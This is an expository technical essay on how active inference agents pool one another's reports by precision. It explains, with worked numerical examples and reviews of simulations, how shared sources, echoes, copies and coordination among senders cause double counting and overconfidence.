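# Pooling agents' reports by precision when the senders are not independent

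## How agents pool one another's reports by precision

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action that began in neuroscience and that engineers now also use to build software agents. An active inference agent has a model of how the world produces its observations, and it uses this model to infer their likely causes. When several such agents share a world and communicate, each must decide how much to revise its beliefs in response to another's message. Usually, the agent weights each message by its precision, which is high when the message's expected error is small. This method comes from ordinary statistics and is correct only if the senders' errors are independent.

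The hidden state is the fact or quantity that the agents want to know, such as the level of a river or whether a predator is near. They never observe it directly, but they have a generative model. In *pymdp*, their guide to an open-source Python library for such agents, Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2022) define a generative model as a probabilistic specification of how observations come about. Two parts of the model matter for pooling. The prior is the agent's belief before it hears anything, and the likelihood gives the probability of each observation under each possible hidden state.

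The agent updates its belief by finding the distribution over hidden states with the lowest variational free energy. Free energy is higher when the belief explains the observations poorly or lies further from the prior. If the agent can search over all distributions, the one it finds is exactly the posterior given by Bayes' rule. But this posterior depends on the agent's own generative model, so an agent whose model is wrong about its senders can minimise free energy perfectly and still be much too confident.

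Precision is one divided by the variance of an error. A report whose error has variance 2 has precision 0.5.

### A report as one more observation channel

In active inference, an agent treats what another agent says as an observation and updates on it as it would on a sight or a sound, so communication needs no special mechanism. Friston, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Generative models, linguistic communication and active inference*, simulated agents that play Twenty Questions in this way. The agents exchange only words, since no outside state of the world produces any of their observations, and such an exchange naturally ends with both holding the same beliefs. So when a group of agents converges, the agreement may have come from the conversation alone.

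In most applications, the agents observe an outside world. Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Federated inference and belief sharing*, simulated three lookouts placed back to back, each with a view of about a third of the horizon. A visitor, who might be friend or foe, walked around them. Each lookout had visual channels and three auditory channels, which carried the others' beliefs about the visitor's location, closeness and friendliness. With the auditory channels working, the third lookout had a firm belief about the visitor's location by the third time step. Without them, it had no firm belief until the fifth, when the visitor came into its view.

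The experimenters cut the lookouts off from one another by reducing the precision of the auditory likelihood to zero while leaving the channels in place. At zero precision, every sound is equally probable whatever the state of the world, so hearing one teaches the listener nothing. *Precision and False Perceptual Inference* describes the other extreme, infinite precision, where the state completely determines the observation. The setting between these two extremes is the receiver's trust in the channel.

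A receiver can also keep a separate channel for each sender. In *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference*, Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues (2022) simulated a social network whose members do this as they read one another's posts and try to work out which of two rival ideas is true. One parameter sets how reliably a neighbour's hashtag reflects what the neighbour believes. A further precision strengthens the link between post and truth when the neighbour's belief is correct. Since each agent judges correctness by its own beliefs, it expects to learn most from neighbours who already agree with it. Albarracin and colleagues added this to reproduce confirmation bias, and echo chambers formed. They also cite earlier work arguing that echo chambers are fragile because their members' minds are synchronised and therefore liable to make the same mistakes. If that is right, these agents give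 the highest precision to the senders whose errors are most likely to coincide.

### Which precision stands for trust

Authors in the field disagree about which precision should be called trust. Parr and Friston (2017), in *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference*, distinguish three in the kind of model that most of these agents use. Sensory precision belongs to the likelihood and measures how tightly observations follow hidden states. Transition precision measures how predictably the world changes from one moment to the next. Policy precision measures how confident the agent is in its beliefs about which course of action to pursue.

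In *Trust as Extended Control*, a review of how people come to trust robots, Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021) lean towards treating trust as the precision of beliefs about transitions, meaning how a partner will respond to one's actions. They concede that a partner could also be untrustworthy by behaving so ambiguously that its actions reveal little about its state, which would be a matter of likelihood precision. They leave the question open and propose fitting active-inference models to people's choices to see which of the fitted precisions tracks established measures of trust.

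*Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (Shah and Pashea, 2026) uses policy precision. Its agent plays an investment game with four partners and keeps a separate confidence level for each. Confidence in a partner rises when the agent's model had assigned the partner's actual response a probability above one half, and falls otherwise. The agent therefore becomes highly confident in a partner who always cheats, because that partner is easy to predict. In the simulations, confidence was lower when the partner's responses were more surprising (partial correlation −0.66) and was almost unrelated to payoff (0.09, with an interval that spans zero). Confidence changes how decisively the agent acts, while its beliefs about the partner come from ordinary inference.

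That account does not help with pooling, though it may be a good account of knowing where one stands with somebody. On the report's side, likelihood precision determines how far the receiver's belief moves. Transition precision governs how quickly old beliefs become outdated, and policy precision matters only after the belief has formed. Schoeller and colleagues mention a narrower notion, epistemic trust, which is confidence in somebody as a source of knowledge. Its natural counterpart is the likelihood precision of a sender's channel.

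### The pooling rule and the step that assumes independence

Suppose the receiver's prior belief about the hidden state x is Gaussian, a bell curve, with mean m₀ and precision π₀. Each sender i reports a number rᵢ, which equals x plus a Gaussian error with mean zero and precision πᵢ. Bayes' rule gives

p(x | r₁, …, rₙ) ∝ p(x) · p(r₁, …, rₙ | x)

The last factor is the joint likelihood, the probability of this whole set of reports if x were the true state. The receiver now replaces it with a product:

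p(r₁, …, rₙ | x) = p(r₁ | x) · p(r₂ | x) · … · p(rₙ | x)

The equation holds if the reports are independent given the state, meaning that for any fixed value of x, knowing one report's error doesn't help predict another's. Without that assumption, the receiver must use the longer product p(r₁ | x) · p(r₂ | x, r₁) · p(r₃ | x, r₁, r₂) and so on, which conditions each report on the earlier ones. Independence lets the receiver drop the earlier reports from these factors.

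The rest is algebra. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(x | r₁, …, rₙ) = −½π₀(x − m₀)² − ½π₁(x − r₁)² − … − ½πₙ(x − rₙ)² + constant

A sum of parabolas is a parabola, so the posterior is Gaussian again. Its precision π comes from the terms in x², and its mean m from the position of the peak:

π = π₀ + π₁ + … + πₙ

m = (π₀m₀ + π₁r₁ + … + πₙrₙ) / π

The precision of the pooled estimate is the sum of the reports' precisions, and its mean is the average of the reports' means, weighted by precision. Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting, and the Kalman filter, engineers' standard tool for tracking a moving object, uses it at every update. The receiver gets the same result whether it combines the reports all at once or one at a time, in any order.

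For a yes/no state the same product makes log-odds add. The log-odds of "yes" are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "no", and

log-odds after = log-odds before + the sum over senders of log [p(rᵢ | yes) / p(rᵢ | no)]

If each sender is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, each "yes" adds log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to the receiver's log odds, and each "no" subtracts the same amount. A receiver that starts from even odds and hears four yeses ends up at 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. Parr and Friston treat sensory precision as an exponent on the likelihood, so for these senders it multiplies the 1.39. With a precision of one half, the four yeses would give odds of 16 to 1, and with a precision of zero they would have no effect. If all four senders were only repeating the same notice, and it was right 80% of the time, the correct odds would be 4 to 1.

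In practice, the product of likelihoods is easy to overlook because the software computes it. Heins and colleagues explain that each observation channel in the pymdp library has its own array of probabilities, conditional only on the hidden states. The update in the lookout model of Friston and colleagues sums log-likelihood messages over channels, which is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods. The social-network agents of Albarracin and colleagues go further and assume that their neighbours' beliefs do not affect one another, even though those neighbours read each other's posts in the simulation. The library is not at fault, since a builder could add a hidden state for an error that several channels share. But a builder who simply adds each new peer as another channel assumes independence, probably without noticing.

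Some agents built on large language models also use this rule. In *Subjective-Graph LLM Agents for Simulating Uncertainty in Classroom Social Perception*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated 12 school classes whose pupils tell one another how able they think their classmates are. For each message, a language model gives the sender a trust weight between 0 and 1, and the sender states its own uncertainty on the same scale. The precision of the message is the trust weight times one minus the uncertainty, divided by 0.3², with a floor of 0.01. For example, a trust weight of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.2 give a precision of 8. The receiver then combines the messages one by one using the Gaussian formulas above. The update does not account for the possibility that two classmates may have got their opinion from the same third classmate, or that a friend may be repeating in the third round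 what it said in the first.

It is unknown whether this made the simulated pupils overconfident, because Yang and colleagues treat the variance of the beliefs as internal bookkeeping and do not check it against actual errors. When they ran the system without the language model's trust scores, the final ranking error (one minus the rank correlation between the order the class perceived and the true order) was 0.131, compared with 0.124 with the scores. The spread between runs was about 0.008 in each case. On that evidence, the trust scores did little for accuracy.

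### A worked example with a shared error

Suppose the hidden state is today's river level, in decimetres relative to its usual mark. The receiver's prior has mean 0 and variance 1. All the senders read the same gauge, which has slipped on its post by an unknown amount with variance 1, and each sender makes its own reading error, also with variance 1. Each report therefore has error variance 2, half of it shared and half private.

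With a single report, the independence rule gives the correct posterior variance. The report adds 0.5 to the prior precision of 1, so the variance is 1/1.5, or 0.67. With four reports, the rule adds four times 0.5 and gets a precision of 3 and a variance of 0.33, which is too low. The correct variance can be calculated from the average of the four reports, which contains all their information about the river because the senders are interchangeable. Averaging reduces the variance of the private errors to 1/4, but the gauge error is the same in every report, so its variance stays at 1. The average therefore has an error variance of 1.25 and a precision of 0.8, which gives a posterior precision of 1.8 and a variance of 0.56.

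With 32 reports, the independence rule gives a precision of 17 and a variance of 0.06, but the correct variance is 0.51. Adding more senders cannot reduce it below 0.5, because the error they share does not average out.

| Reports | Variance the independence rule states | Correct variance | Actual mean squared error of the rule's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
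| 32 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The last column shows that double counting makes the estimate less accurate as well as making the receiver overconfident. If four reports average 1.8, the independence rule puts the river at 1.2 when the correct answer is 0.8, because it counts agreement that comes from the shared gauge as evidence about the river. Four reports pooled this way are no more useful to the receiver than one. In this example the rule does best with two reports and gets worse from the third onwards. With 32 reports, its error is nearly back at 1, the error of a receiver that ignored every report.

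The longer product shows where the surplus comes from. A receiver that knew the true level and the first report could expect half of the first report's error to recur in the second. The second report therefore adds a precision of 0.17 rather than 0.5, the third adds 0.08 and the fourth 0.05. Together, the four reports have the precision of 1.6 independent ones.

Pooling by precision requires the senders' errors to be independent, but not their reports. Even with 32 separate and sound gauges, which leave only the private reading errors, any two reports would correlate at 1/2 because both follow the river. The common slip raises that correlation to 2/3. Good senders agree with one another, so a receiver that discounted reports whenever they agreed would lose its best evidence. If errors offset one another, the independence rule is too cautious, but a common source normally pushes them in the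 same direction.

### Four ways independence fails

Senders who rely on the same source, instrument or method inherit its errors. Suppose a traveller asks four townspeople the time. Each answers honestly from their own watch, but all four answers are five minutes fast because everyone in town sets their watch by the station clock, which is five minutes fast. Software agents that run on the same underlying model or query the same database can share errors in the same way.

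An agent can also hear its own belief back from others. Anna tells a colleague that she thinks the corner bakery is about to close. A neighbour who heard this from the colleague later tells Anna the same thing, and now she is sure. Under the Gaussian rule, a receiver whose belief has variance 1 will halve that variance to 0.5 if it hears the belief back and treats it as a new report of variance 1, although nobody has learned anything. The simulated lookouts do not hear themselves, and Friston and colleagues give avoiding double counting as the technical reason. But a lookout's belief can still return through a neighbour, whose next broadcast may already contain what the neighbour has just heard.

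A single report can also arrive from several apparently separate senders, as when someone reads about an accident in four newspapers that all printed the same agency dispatch. The senders then have no private errors for pooling to cancel. If the four river reports had been copies of one reading, the correct variance would have been 0.67, the same as after a single report, but the independence rule would still have given 0.33.

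Deliberate coordination is different in kind, because the senders are real, separate and possibly well informed, and they agree beforehand on what to say. Suppose three garages in a small town agree on the same expensive diagnosis before a motorist asks each of them for an opinion. The garages choose their error, so it need not have the zero mean that the Gaussian rule requires, and it need not resemble their past errors. They may have given honest, independent opinions on cheap repairs for years. If the motorist estimates their precision from those years, the estimate reflects only how they reported when little money was at stake.

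Agents that report exactly what they believe can still share an upstream error or have their own beliefs reported back to them. Copying can be honest or deceptive. Newspapers reprint dispatches openly, but a café owner who writes ten glowing reviews under ten names is using what computer scientists call Sybil identities, many apparent senders controlled by one party. Of these causes of dependence, only coordination always requires a decision, and even that can be benign, as when a committee agrees on a common line to avoid confusing the public. Honest senders will usually say where a report came from if asked, but senders with something to gain may lie about its source as well as its content.

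## Why trust set sender by sender cannot prevent double counting

A receiver already has one adjustable number for every sender, the precision of that sender's channel. It is tempting to deal with copies, echoes and shared instruments by choosing those numbers well. The argument that this cannot work is short:

1. A sender's precision describes that sender's errors and nobody else's.
2. Dependence is a relation between the errors of different senders.
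3. A receiver can therefore have every individual precision right and still be unable to work out the correct pooled belief.

The first premise follows from the definition of precision. A receiver could calculate a sender's precision from that sender's past reports and the true river levels, without looking at any other sender. In Bayes' rule, precision describes p(rᵢ | x), the likelihood of a single report. Pooling needs the joint likelihood of all the reports, and many different joint likelihoods are consistent with the same individual likelihoods.

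In the river example, the four senders' reports could be related in at least three ways. The correct posterior variance is 0.33 if the senders read separate gauges, 0.56 if they all read the slipped gauge, and 0.67 if three of them copied the fourth. In all three cases, a receiver that examined the senders one by one would find that each has a precision of 0.5.

If two senders' reports each have an error variance of 2 and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of the reports has an error variance of 1 + ρ. That is 2 when one sender copies the other, 1 when they are independent, and close to 0 when their errors nearly always cancel. Real sources show both positive and negative dependence. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), a paper on reconciling conflicting databases, describes sources that copy another's values without attribution and sources that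 deliberately contradict another's values, cancelling its vote in a simple majority count.

### Trusting every sender less

A receiver who suspects that the senders in a given group share a source can correct for it by trusting each sender less. If the receiver gives each of the four gauge readers a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the usual pooling rule produces the correct precision of 1.8 and the correct mean. But the receiver cannot arrive at 0.2 by assessing each reader separately, because the correct weight depends on who else is in the group.

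| Senders reading the gauge | Correct weight per report | Correct total for all reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

In this example, the correct weight for each of n senders is 1/(n + 1), but the general formula must also account for how much error each pair of senders shares. The weight falls from the first row to the last because more senders are reading the same gauge, even though none of them has become less accurate.

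A receiver that set each sender's weight at 0.2 and then heard from 32 senders would state a variance of 0.14, but its mean squared error would be 0.79, compared with 0.51 for the correct method. A weight can also be too low. With a weight of 0.03 and only four senders, the receiver's mean squared error would be 0.81 instead of 0.56, because it would ignore most of what the senders know.

Suppose a fifth sender joins the four, with its own gauge and the same error variance of 2. Its report should count for the full 0.5, while each of the others should still count for 0.2. Because all five have the same individual precision, a rule based only on individual precisions can't distinguish the fifth sender from the rest. A uniform discount would also weaken the fifth report, which is the one the receiver most needs.

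The reply is partly right. If the senders never change and all of them always report, a builder can set the discounted weights once and leave them alone. But each weight then depends on the whole group, even though it is stored separately for one sender, so the weights become wrong as soon as a sender doesn't report. If only three of the four gauge readers report, for example, each should get a weight of 0.25.

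Some programs that reconcile conflicting sources do make a source's weight depend on which other sources are counted. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), an experimental comparison of such programs, describes one named DEPEN. For each source already counted, DEPEN multiplies the new source's vote by 1 − c·p, where p is the probability that the two are dependent and c is the probability that a copier copied this value. If c is 0.8, a source that certainly copies one already-counted source keeps a fifth of its vote.

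### Learning trust from agreement

A receiver often never learns the true state, so it cannot use senders' errors to estimate their precision. A common substitute is to measure how far each sender's reports usually are from the pooled estimate. *Rating through Voting* (2012) describes a loop for product ratings that pools the ratings, gives each rater less weight the further they are from the result, and pools again. The aim is for careless raters to lose influence with each round.

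*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) reports that several methods for estimating sources' reliability assume that the sources do not copy one another, which amounts to assuming that true claims tend to coincide while false ones tend to differ. But when one source copies another's false claim, the false claims coincide too.

In one example, ten senders report on many separate questions. Five are honest and have independent errors of variance 1. The other five are copies of one report, whose error also has variance 1. The receiver starts with no opinion and weights all ten equally, so the pooled error is half the copies' shared error plus a tenth of each honest sender's error.

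An honest sender's distance from this pool combines nine tenths of its own error, a tenth of each of the other four honest errors, and half the copies' shared error. Squaring and adding gives 0.81 + 0.04 + 0.25, a variance of 1.10. A copy's distance combines half the shared error and a tenth of each of the five honest errors, which gives 0.25 + 0.05, or 0.30. All ten senders are equally accurate, but the copies look better because they make up half the pool and pull it towards their shared report. If the receiver treats these variances as the senders' error variances, it gives each copy a precision of 3.33 and each honest sender 0.91, a ratio of about 3.7.

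In the next round the copies hold 79% of the weight, so the pool moves even closer to them. The variance of an honest sender's distance from the pool is now 1.54, compared with 0.055 for a copy, so a copy's precision rises to 28 times an honest sender's.

| Pooling round | Copies' share of the weight | Variance the receiver states | Actual error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 50% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
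| 2 | 79% | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.01 | 0.93 |

The receiver becomes more certain and less accurate with every round. It ends up relying only on the copies, and its actual error variance is 1 while its stated variance is practically zero. The best pool would treat the five copies as one sender and have an error variance of 0.17.

Copies can gain almost all the weight even when they make up less than half the group. With three copies and seven honest senders, the copies' share rises from 30% to 96% in five reweightings. With two copies among ten senders, the copies' share settles at a third, although a fair share would be a ninth. If those two copies start with half the weight, however, they end up with all of it.

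De Kerchove and Van Dooren (2007) noticed in *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System* that weighting by inverse distance can have several solutions. They attribute that version to Laureti, Moret and colleagues (2006), whose *Information filtering via Iterative Refinement* examines a single cheater trying to raise one object's score while everyone else rates honestly. The method handles a lone cheater well, because if she exaggerates wildly, her weight falls so far that an even higher rating from her would lower the object's score.

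De Kerchove and Van Dooren set a rater's weight to a constant minus the rater's mean squared distance from the pool. They proved that this version converges to a single solution if the constant is large enough to keep the weights from going negative. They tested it on 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people, plus ratings from 237 added spammers who gave every film except one favourite the lowest mark. The spammers changed the films' scores by a total of 267 points with this weighting and 638 with a plain average. When the added raters marked at random instead, the totals were 182 and 259.

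The filter works against a small group with an extreme shared error, but a group whose shared error is of ordinary size benefits from it. It worked against the spammers, even though they shared an error almost as completely as the five copies do, because they made up only a fifth of the raters and gave all the lowest marks, which is very far from what ordinary viewers give. In the ten-sender example, two copies lose weight in the first reweighting only if their shared error has a variance above 1.33, a third more than an honest sender's.

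A guarantee of one solution does not prevent double counting. If the receiver applies the formula of de Kerchove and Van Dooren to the five honest senders and five copies, with the constant at 2, about as low as it can go here, the copies get 88% of the weight. With the constant at 4 they get 57%, and as it grows the result approaches a plain average, which still counts the five copies as five separate reports. De Kerchove and Van Dooren's statistical interpretation of the formula assumes independent ratings. For raters who first earn trust and then cheat together, they suggest looking for coordinated ratings, which means comparing raters with one another.

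Agents built on active inference may be especially prone to this mistake. Schoeller and colleagues argue that an agent's confidence in its model of another agent depends partly on how well it can use itself as that model, and that two agents with the same model can predict each other. That seems a sensible basis for trust when two agents carry a table together, but not when they pool reports, because agents with the same model are also likely to share its mistakes.

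### Scoring senders against what actually happened

The bias towards copies disappears if the receiver later learns the true state and scores each sender against it. After enough questions, each of the ten senders has a mean squared error of 1, so the receiver gives honest senders and copies the same precision. Reporting close to the pooled estimate no longer raises the precision a sender is given.

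But this only takes the receiver back to the first row of the table, with a stated variance of 0.10 and an actual one of 0.30. The scores are correct. They are individual precisions, and the argument at the start of this section assumed that the receiver had those right. The four gauge readers would each earn a precision of 0.5 in the same way, and the receiver would be as overconfident about the river as before. More days of data would only make it surer of the 0.5. (If the gauge were off by the same amount every day, the receiver could learn the offset and subtract it. The difficulty comes from a gauge that slips afresh each day.)

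The record of outcomes shows that on days when one gauge reader's report was too high, the others' reports tended to be too high as well. A receiver that kept everyone's errors side by side could see this pattern, but it loses that information if it keeps only a separate score for each sender.

### Confidence in one partner at a time

Shah and Pashea's investment game shows what this kind of trust can do, since the agent's confidence in a partner depends only on what that partner does. They also ran a version in which the agent updated its confidence as usual but could not use it when choosing what to do. The confidence estimates moved about as much in both versions, but the agent spread its probability less widely over the 5,184 combinations of partner and investment plan when confidence could influence the choice. The entropy of that distribution was 0.77 lower, on a scale where 8.55 would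 mean all combinations were equally likely. Average earnings were also slightly higher, but the interval for the difference included zero.

Precision here regulates commitment. It affects beliefs only indirectly, because an agent that commits differently also meets different partners and so collects different evidence.

Keeping the four confidences separate helped here. When Shah and Pashea made the agent pool its evidence into a single confidence, the correlation between confidence and surprise weakened from −0.66 to −0.45.

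Shah and Pashea also had a partner with an exploitative character switch from a trusting to a hostile attitude at round 31 of 120, which cut its chance of cooperating from 70% to 10%. The agent's earlier confidence could continue to shape its choices after the switch. This lag is partly deliberate, because each round's confidence starts from the previous round's to smooth out changes. The agent also cannot infer that its confidence is out of date, because the confidence estimate sits outside its generative model. Shah and Pashea suggest adding a mechanism to detect change and discount old confidence. Simply making confidence more reactive did not consistently improve earnings. Despite the lag, the agent with adjustable confidence earned about 58 points more over the episode than an agent without it.

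A faster tracker would help a receiver notice that a sender has become less accurate, but not that a sender has given up its own gauge and started reading the common one, if the error variance is 2 before and after. The sender's track record stays just as good, so a sender-by-sender tracker has no change to detect. The game could not show this problem, because its partners are scripted to respond separately and evidence about one never changes the agent's confidence in another. If two partners had agreed to turn hostile together, the agent would have had to learn about each betrayal separately.

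### The Gaia Network

The Gaia Network is a proposal to pool beliefs on a much larger scale. In a white paper, Rafael Kaufmann and his team at the company Digital Gaia describe a network of active inference agents that reuse one another's beliefs and jointly estimate one large model of the world. Each node models some part of the world, such as one farm. A plant scientist testing a new maize variety, for example, would query the network to find out how much a certain breeding technique usually raises yields. The network would return a pooled distribution, which the scientist's node would adopt as its prior. After the trial, the node would publish its posterior for others to pool.

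Each node infers its own weights for the pool, using what the designers call "metamodels". The simplest are "beauty contest" models, which add up the credit that other nodes have given a contribution, measured by how much it reduced each node's free energy. Others analyse the network of contributors for signs of poor work or fraud. The most elaborate ones estimate a study's quality from its publisher's credentials, its code and independent checks of its data. A node could also learn a separate precision for each source.

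For now, the design can be judged only from its written description. Kaufmann Nedal, the white paper's lead author, who is listed there under his full name, stated that the team had not fully implemented or validated the trust models or the economic system based on free energy, and that a small, controlled pilot did not depend on either. The designers have also acknowledged that the basic architecture does not by itself detect collusion, and that detecting it would need mechanisms they had yet to develop.

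The beauty contest is the weakest of the metamodels because it comes close to learning trust from agreement. Suppose a node credits each report by how much it reduces the node's uncertainty. In the river example, the first report earns 0.20 nats (a unit of information). If the node mistakes an exact copy for a new report, the copy earns another 0.14 nats. Other nodes then treat this credit as a sign of quality. These nodes have often adopted the same pooled beliefs as priors, so their judgments are not independent either.

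Like scoring against outcomes, metamodels that check credentials, code and data can identify careless work, but two careful studies may still rely on the same flawed input. The pilot had shared inputs that could carry such flaws. Each node was responsible for one piece of land and combined the projects' own records with public satellite data, and the developers used GPT-4 to help turn expert knowledge and field reports into the underlying model. An error in the satellite data or the model's structure would reach many nodes, and each could still pass a quality check. Only the metamodels that analyse connections between contributors assess the group, and they would have to change how reports count together. Lowering the weight of suspicious contributors one at a time would bring back the problem of the 0.2.

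Publishing posteriors also feeds the old pool back into the new one. Suppose the pooled distribution has a precision of 4, and ten nodes adopt it as their prior. Each adds new data with a precision of 1 and publishes a posterior with a precision of 5. The correct new precision is 14, but adding up the ten posteriors gives 50 because the old pool is counted ten times. The designers describe something closer to averaging the posteriors' parameters, which would avoid that false confidence but still give the old pool 80% of the weight in the new mean, when its correct share is 29%.

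Adding contributors averages out noise only when their errors are independent, and contributors who rely on the same gauge share its error. The designers expect the network to withstand bad contributions because, in their view, these only add noise, and because nodes can go back and reweight the intact record of earlier contributions. That record is useful, since a node that later discovers a common source can redo its sums.

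In the white paper, Kaufmann and his team suggest calculating contributors' credit with Shapley values, which could meet the argument. A contributor's Shapley value is the amount it adds on average over all the orders in which the group could have assembled. When credit is measured in precision, each of the four gauge readers gets 0.2 and the fifth sender, which has its own gauge, gets 0.5, which are the weights that correct pooling requires. But the node gets these values only if the model it uses to calculate them already includes the shared gauge. If it uses a separate accuracy estimate for each source, as the white paper's description suggests, all five senders get 0.5.

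## Choosing what agents send to one another

In the Gaia example, simply adding the reported precisions would have given the correct result if each node had published only what its new data added, rather than its whole posterior. So a builder should decide what a message contains before deciding how much to trust its sender.

Sending a message also uses bandwidth. A Gaussian belief about a position in three dimensions takes nine numbers: three for the mean and six for the covariance matrix, which holds a variance for each coordinate and a covariance for each pair. In d dimensions the count is d(d + 3)/2, so a belief about 30 quantities takes 495 numbers. A belief about a yes/no state takes only one, the log-odds.

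### Sending the whole belief

In posterior sharing, every agent broadcasts its current belief and adds its peers' beliefs to its own. The lookouts of Friston and colleagues work this way. Let ℓₙ be the log-likelihood of agent n's newest observation and bₙ the logarithm of its belief just before that observation. An agent on its own ends up with ℓₙ + bₙ, plus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With posterior sharing it ends up with

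log belief of agent n = ℓₙ + bₙ + the sum over peers m of (ℓₘ + bₘ) + constant

(The original formula splits b into one message from past beliefs and one from expected future ones.) Friston and colleagues point out that this differs formally from Bayesian updating, in which an agent takes in the likelihoods of conditionally independent observations. Their lookouts also take in one another's priors, which leads to a consensus that Friston and colleagues liken to a "hive mind".

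Each call conveys a full probability distribution, so listeners give most weight to confident lookouts and almost none to unsure ones. The lookouts call while they are still looking, so each call is a prediction from what the caller saw one time step earlier. If the caller has misjudged which way the visitor is walking, its neighbours adopt the mistake. Communication did not always help in the simulation, and at the third time step the first lookout, which saw the visitor from the start, had a slightly higher free energy with communication than without it.

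Adding up priors is correct when they rest on separate evidence. Two hydrologists who have studied the same river in different decades should add together what they know, but only once. After the first exchange, each one's belief contains the other's, and a second exchange would count it again. If N agents start from the same prior b, even the first exchange counts b too many times. Sharing posteriors gives the sum of all the ℓ's plus N times b, but the correct belief is that sum plus b.

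### Echo chambers and self-doubt

*Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024) simulates how the repeated prior affects a group of agents searching for a stationary object. The agents move around a graph, a set of places joined by paths. At each place, an agent checks whether the object is visible, using a sensor that is right 80% of the time. The agents tell one another where they think the object is.

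Çatal and colleagues produced an echo chamber by giving two agents the same slight prior belief that the object was at location 11 or 13, and restricting their movement so that they could not gather evidence about its real position. The agents exchanged posteriors and grew surer of those two locations at every step. The researchers found that agents in this condition usually stay stuck unless they all change their beliefs enough at the same time.

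An agent receives its peer's ℓ plus its peer's b, so if the two have the same prior, the agent's new belief counts that prior twice. Suppose both agents think location 11 is twice as likely as some other location, and neither observes anything relevant to the question. Each exchange squares the odds, so they go from 2:1 to 4:1, then 16:1, then 256:1. With N agents, each exchange raises the odds to the power N. The object never moves, so no uncertainty about its movement weakens the old belief between rounds.

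The other simulation had four agents who all began with a strong false belief that the object was at location 1. They could move wherever the graph allowed, and eventually all four visited location 1 and did not see the object there. They still believed it was there, because what they heard from the others outweighed what they saw. Çatal and colleagues call this self-doubt.

With this sensor, an agent at location 1 is four times as likely to see nothing if the object is elsewhere (0.8 against 0.2), so each failure to see it should divide the odds on location 1 by four. Suppose the odds on location 1 over some other place start at 8 to 1, and all four agents look there and see nothing. Four independent failures should lower the odds to 1 to 32. With posterior sharing, each agent first lowers its own odds to 2 to 1 and then multiplies the four agents' odds together, which gives 16 to 1. After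 another round of seeing nothing, the odds are 256 to 1. Any starting odds above about 6.3 to 1 will keep growing each time all four agents look at location 1 and see nothing.

One repair is for agents to keep sending whole beliefs but combine them differently. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (2026), each simulated scientist, which minimises free energy, raises its own belief and those it hears to powers that sum to one, then multiplies them. Two agents with equal weights and odds of 2 to 1 then stay at 2 to 1 however often they exchange beliefs, which prevents this kind of echo chamber. However, they also treat independent evidence as repetition. If both start undecided and each makes an independent observation worth 4 to 1, their pooled odds are 4 to 1 when they should be 16 to 1.

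### Sending only the new evidence

Çatal and colleagues prefer to change the message. In likelihood sharing, an agent sends ℓ and keeps b to itself. A receiver then adds up

log belief of agent n = bₙ + ℓₙ + the sum over peers m of ℓₘ + constant

which contains one prior, the receiver's own. In the search task, the sender passes on where it is and whether it saw the object, and the receiver updates as if it had stood there and looked. When Çatal and colleagues reran both simulations from the same starting beliefs, the echo chamber and the self-doubt disappeared. Pitliya et al. (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, also share beliefs through likelihood messages, in agents that model one another's beliefs in order to avoid colliding.

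The message stays the same length, since a Gaussian likelihood in three dimensions also takes nine numbers. A sender that cannot separate its newest evidence from its belief can subtract its belief before the observation from its belief afterwards. *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference* (2026) uses this difference for teams of robots. Each robot counts the team's last agreed belief only once and adds the differences it receives from the others. For Gaussian beliefs and others with the same additive structure, the result is exactly what a central computer with all the data would get. If some differences are missing, the result is still correct for the evidence that has arrived.

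Çatal and colleagues tried every combination of starting places and object locations five times each, and counted how often either of two agents found the object. Both kinds of sharing did better than not communicating and better than moving at random, but likelihood sharing did no better than posterior sharing. This counts less against likelihood sharing than it might seem, because agents in this task usually start with a uniform belief over the object's possible locations, and counting that belief twice leaves it uniform. The score also ignores confidence, so an overconfident agent that walks to the right place does as well as one with a sensible belief. The case for likelihood sharing rests on the algebra and on two staged situations, and nobody has yet shown that it finds more objects than posterior sharing.

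Likelihood sharing is more vulnerable to lost and duplicated messages than posterior sharing. If a posterior is lost, the next one makes up for it, but later likelihoods don't make up for a lost one. If the network delivers a likelihood twice, the receiver counts it twice. A sequence number on each message, one extra number in ten, lets the receiver discard duplicates and request missing messages.

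The deeper limitation is that the receiver still multiplies the likelihoods together, and Çatal and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats the other agents as extra independent observers. Graf (2026) writes in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* that errors are routinely not independent in groups of cooperating robots. If the four searchers all run the same image-recognition model and it cannot recognise the object under a tarpaulin, four failures to see it provide no more evidence than one.

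We can separate the two kinds of double counting in the river example. Suppose the receiver reads no gauge and shares a prior precision of 1 with the four gauge readers. Each reader's posterior has a precision of 1.5.

| What the four readers send | Receiver's precision | Variance it states |
|---|---|---|
| Posteriors | 7 | 0.14 |
| Likelihoods | 3 | 0.33 |
| Correct result | 1.8 | 0.56 |

Likelihood sharing removes the four extra copies of the prior, which make up most of the surplus here. It leaves the surplus of 1.2 from the slipped gauge, because that error is in the likelihoods.

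### Subtracting what a link has already carried

Likelihood sharing also requires every agent to hear from every other agent. Ten agents have 45 pairs and 200 agents have 19,900, so agents in larger groups usually send messages only to a few neighbours. Suppose three agents stand in a line, A–B–C, with no prior information. A's observation has precision 1, B's has precision 2 and C's has precision 4, so the correct total precision is 7. If each agent sends its likelihood to its neighbours, B reaches 7, but A stops at 3 and C at 6 because neither learns what the agent at the other end saw. *Multi Sensor Data Fusion* (Durrant-Whyte, 2001) shows that whenever agents send only their own new observations, information never travels further than one link.

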